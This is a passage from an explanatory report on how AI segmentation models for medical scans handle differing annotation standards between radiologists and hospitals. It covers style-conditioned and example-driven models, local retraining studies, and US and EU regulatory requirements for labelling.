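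Ranking masks by size can create styles where none exist. Suppose four radiologists have identical habits, and each places the edge with a random error of standard deviation 1 mm. After sorting, the edge of the smallest mask lies on average 1.03 mm inside the correct edge, the next 0.30 mm inside, the third 0.30 mm outside and the largest 1.03 mm outside. A model trained on these sorted masks would appear to learn the styles of four consistent experts. The lung results therefore show that the systems can draw smaller or larger masks on request, but not that they can imitate a particular person.

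The other two datasets come closer to a real test. Four senior radiologists annotated the throat cancers. DiffOSeg improved on D-Persona by 1.4 and 1.3 points for two of the radiologists and was slightly worse for the other two. In the prostate data, each image had only one human mask. Elgebaly and colleagues created the other three masks with networks trained on different hospitals' data, so ProSona learned to imitate machine versions of each hospital's style.

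A model that imitates annotators well can still offer a new hospital only the styles in its training data, and Zhang and colleagues leave adapting to unseen experts for future work. If an annotator drifted during the project, that person's setting reproduces a mixture of their earlier and later styles. Prompting ProSona with a word such as "inclusive" also can't make it leave out the hilum, because its training connected words only with size or with a hospital's style. A hospital choosing among existing settings should therefore compare them all with masks its own staff drew from scratch.

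### Showing a model a few local masks

Other models take the label standard from one or more example scans with masks, supplied by the user, and label new scans the same way without further training. *Show and Segment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Iris, for 3D scans.

Suppose a hospital gives Iris one liver scan with its own mask. A network first turns the scan into features, a list of numbers for each position that describes what the scan shows there. Iris then summarises the example in two ways:

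1. It collects the features of the voxels inside the mask and condenses them into a single list. This describes what the marked tissue looks like.
2. It combines the features with the full-resolution mask, and a small set of learned vectors gathers information from the result. These vectors can describe the surroundings and the position of the edge.

The two summaries together form the task embedding. A second part of the network compares this embedding with a new scan's features and marks the voxels that match. The hospital can store the embedding and reuse it for every later patient. It can also average the embeddings of several examples, or adjust the embedding using local masks while the rest of the network stays fixed.

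Iris learned this procedure from 12 public datasets. In each training step, it received one scan with its mask as an example and labeled another scan from the same dataset. The table compares its Dice scores on new scans from those datasets with those of two earlier example-driven models and an nnU-Net trained separately for each dataset.

| Model | Liver tumours (LiTS) | Abdominal organs (CHAOS) | Average of 12 tasks |
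|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nnU-Net for each dataset | 63.11% | 91.13% | 83.18% |
| Iris | 65.02% | 91.85% | 84.52% |
| Tyche | 37.02% | 62.73% | 61.20% |
| UniverSeg | 36.21% | 60.46% | 58.68% |

Iris matched the specialised networks, while the earlier example-driven models fell far short. But this test doesn't show that Iris follows a changed label standard, because the example and the new scan always came from the same dataset. Iris could have learned each dataset's style from the look of its scans and used the example mask only to identify which organ to mark. A better test would give it the same example scan twice, once with a mask that includes the vena cava and once with a mask that leaves it out, and check whether its masks for new patients change accordingly.

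The first summary also carries little information about the edge. On the 1,500 ml ball, a mask with its edge drawn 1 mm farther out contains only 4% more voxels. If Iris averages the features inside the mask, the extra rim hardly changes the average. Iris would then have to learn a narrow or wide style mainly through the second summary.

Other models of this kind make different trade-offs:

- Rakic, Wong and colleagues, in *Tyche*, also define the task by examples but return several plausible masks, because annotators may disagree even when they follow the same rule.
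- *Atlas is Your Perfect Context* (2025) describes a method that steers existing general-purpose models with a single annotated scan. It reached an average Dice of 80.35% over six datasets. The method is less suited to lesions, which have no fixed place in the body, and to patients whose anatomy differs markedly from the example. Scarred livers may often fall into that category.
- Rakic, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Pancakes*, need no example. Their model divides every scan in a collection according to several different protocols, and the user picks the one that fits.

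*Pancakes* keeps each label's meaning consistent across patients by scoring it over a whole set of images at once. Training counts only the protocol that best matches the available mask, so the others can divide the image differently. The resulting protocols may not include a specific convention such as "liver without the hilum". The evaluation uses the reference masks to pick the best-matching label, so its results show what a user who always chose the best label could achieve.

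For whole livers, a 1 mm difference in style lowers Dice by only about 0.02. A model with a Dice of 0.80 on an organ makes much larger errors, which choosing a good example can't correct. Example-driven models are more promising for large disagreements over what to include than for small differences in margin.

### Correcting the masks or retraining on site

A fixed offset is the easiest mismatch to repair. If local relabelling shows that the model draws the whole liver 1 mm too wide, a program can delete every voxel less than 1 mm inside the surface. On the ball, this removes 4% of the volume. If the volume differences between the model's masks and the new ones have a standard deviation of 4% across 16 relabelled scans, the estimated correction has a standard error of 1%. The personal style of whoever drew the new masks also biases the correction.

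The same correction is unsuitable for lesions, because trimming 1 mm from a lesion of 5 mm radius removes 49% of its volume. A fixed correction also fails if the offset depends on slice thickness, as it does for annotators who follow the visible grey edge.

Another simple fix is to change the probability cut-off. The team raises it from 0.5 until the average predicted volume on the relabelled scans matches the clinic's. This moves the edge most where the network is least certain, which is often where annotation styles differ. Changing the cut-off does little for a network trained only with the soft Dice loss, because its outputs are mostly close to 0 or 1.

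Neither repair can make a model leave out the hilum, so a disagreement about which structures to include usually calls for retraining. Chen and colleagues found that about 30 to 39 local patients were enough to train local models for several organs. The vendor's breast models in their study were trained on roughly 100 to 150 patients, so the local models' advantage did not come from having more data. That advantage was largest where the conventions clearly differed.

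| Structure | Vendor's model | Locally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle group of armpit lymph nodes | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Breast, treated side | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Rectum | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Bladder | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The vendor's lymph node outline contained only the vessels behind a small chest muscle, while the hospital's also included the muscle itself and the nodes between it and the larger muscle in front. Local training reduced the average distance between the model's surface and the clinicians' from 8.2 mm to 1.8 mm.

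Local training also corrected other problems. Some prostate patients had a gel spacer between the prostate and the rectum, which the vendor's model mistook for one organ or the other. The local model was trained on images with spacers and separated them correctly. Spacers are a difference in patients and images, so a gain in Dice after retraining doesn't show that the label standards differed. Chen and colleagues also warn that inconsistent local outlines could cancel the benefit of training on such a small set, and that the model may fail on unusual anatomy.

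Dice may not reflect the improvement that matters to clinicians. *The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial program's standard heart model with one trained on 50 patients from a Korean hospital. Their Dice scores on 30 new patients were almost the same, at 0.948 and 0.954. Three reviewers who didn't know which model had drawn each outline then judged whether they could use it for treatment planning without editing.

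| Reviewer | Standard model, accepted | Locally trained model, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncologist at the hospital | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Radiation oncologist from another hospital | 1 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Medical physicist at the hospital | 4 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Acceptance depended most on the outline's top and bottom ends and on the superior vena cava, the large vein that enters the heart from above. Like the hilum and the end slices of the liver, these are small areas with a strong local convention. The reviewers had agreed on the hospital's guideline beforehand, so acceptance measures how well an outline fits that guideline. The outside oncologist accepted fewer of the local model's outlines than the hospital's own oncologist did, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. One author works for the company that sells the program.

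Annotating 35 training scans for a liver model at half an hour each would take 17.5 hours, and testing needs separate scans. Annotators should draw at least the test masks from scratch. If the existing model already fits most of the organ, adjusting a few style parameters needs fewer scans, as the MS experiment showed.

### Changing the model or changing the clinic

Retraining on local masks assumes that the clinic's standard is better, which can be dangerous. For example, Chen and colleagues' breast model reproduced outlines meant for an older treatment technique.

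The purpose of the measurement should usually determine the annotation rules. If surgeons compare a liver remnant with a published 30% limit, the masks should follow the rules used to set that limit. If the model or the clinic deviates from those rules, it should change. If the limit's source doesn't state its rules, matching the model more closely to the clinic doesn't make the comparison valid.

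If the clinic departs from a published guideline and nobody can give a reason, it makes more sense to change the clinic's practice, as the Montreal oncologists did. If there is a reason, such as a different treatment technique, the model should change, and the hospital should record the reason so it can revisit the choice when the technique changes.

One hospital may also need two annotation standards. Zhang and colleagues note that radiation oncologists may want a wide margin to cover a tumour, whereas surgeons want a precise edge to spare healthy tissue. A single retrained model would have to favour one group or draw a compromise that suits neither. A model with a setting for each use would suit them better, provided that each mask is labelled with the setting that produced it.

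The clinicians who act on the measurement are best placed to choose the standard, while someone else measures how far the model and the annotators depart from it. Drug trials offer a useful example, in which an imaging charter defines before the readings begin which disagreements go to adjudication, and the adjudicator then decides individual cases. If no one explicitly chooses a standard, the software developer sets it by default, because clinicians leave part of each draft the software produces unchanged.

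Any change to the standard also needs a start date. If a patient's earlier scans were measured under the old standard, they need to be remeasured under the new one so that the difference between standards is not mistaken for a change in the patient. For a model with a style setting, this only requires running the old scans again with the new setting.

### What regulators require

US and EU rules deal with how a manufacturer documents its labels much more than with whether those labels match a hospital's practice.

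The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out most of its expectations in guidance, which isn't legally binding but describes what reviewers look for. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians made the labels, manufacturers should also describe the clinicians' expertise and instructions, explain how disagreements were resolved, and assess the variability within and between clinicians. These are largely the records recommended above for liver masks.

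A manufacturer that changes a cleared device may need a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 expects such a plan to contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including how the manufacturer will determine the reference standard
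- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The guidance allows changes that differ between sites, so a manufacturer could plan in advance to adapt a liver model to each hospital's outlines, within the device's intended use. The manufacturer would have to say how it will check those outlines, because a model adapted to unchecked outlines would also learn the hospital's mistakes.

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets data rules for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Manufacturers must manage how they prepare their data, including annotation and labelling. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate. A separate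 annex requires the technical documentation to describe the labelling procedures.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. Under either schedule, Article 10 does not yet bind makers of liver segmentation software in December 2026, and they work under the EU's existing medical device rules. Once the duties apply, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's legal obligations. Some forms of local retraining could count as substantial modification.

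"Free of errors" is hard to apply to a disputed boundary because a mask that includes the portal vein is wrong under one liver protocol and correct under another. Article 10 doesn't specify a protocol, but it refers to the setting of use, which gives manufacturers a reason to state their label standard and check it against those of the hospitals they sell to.
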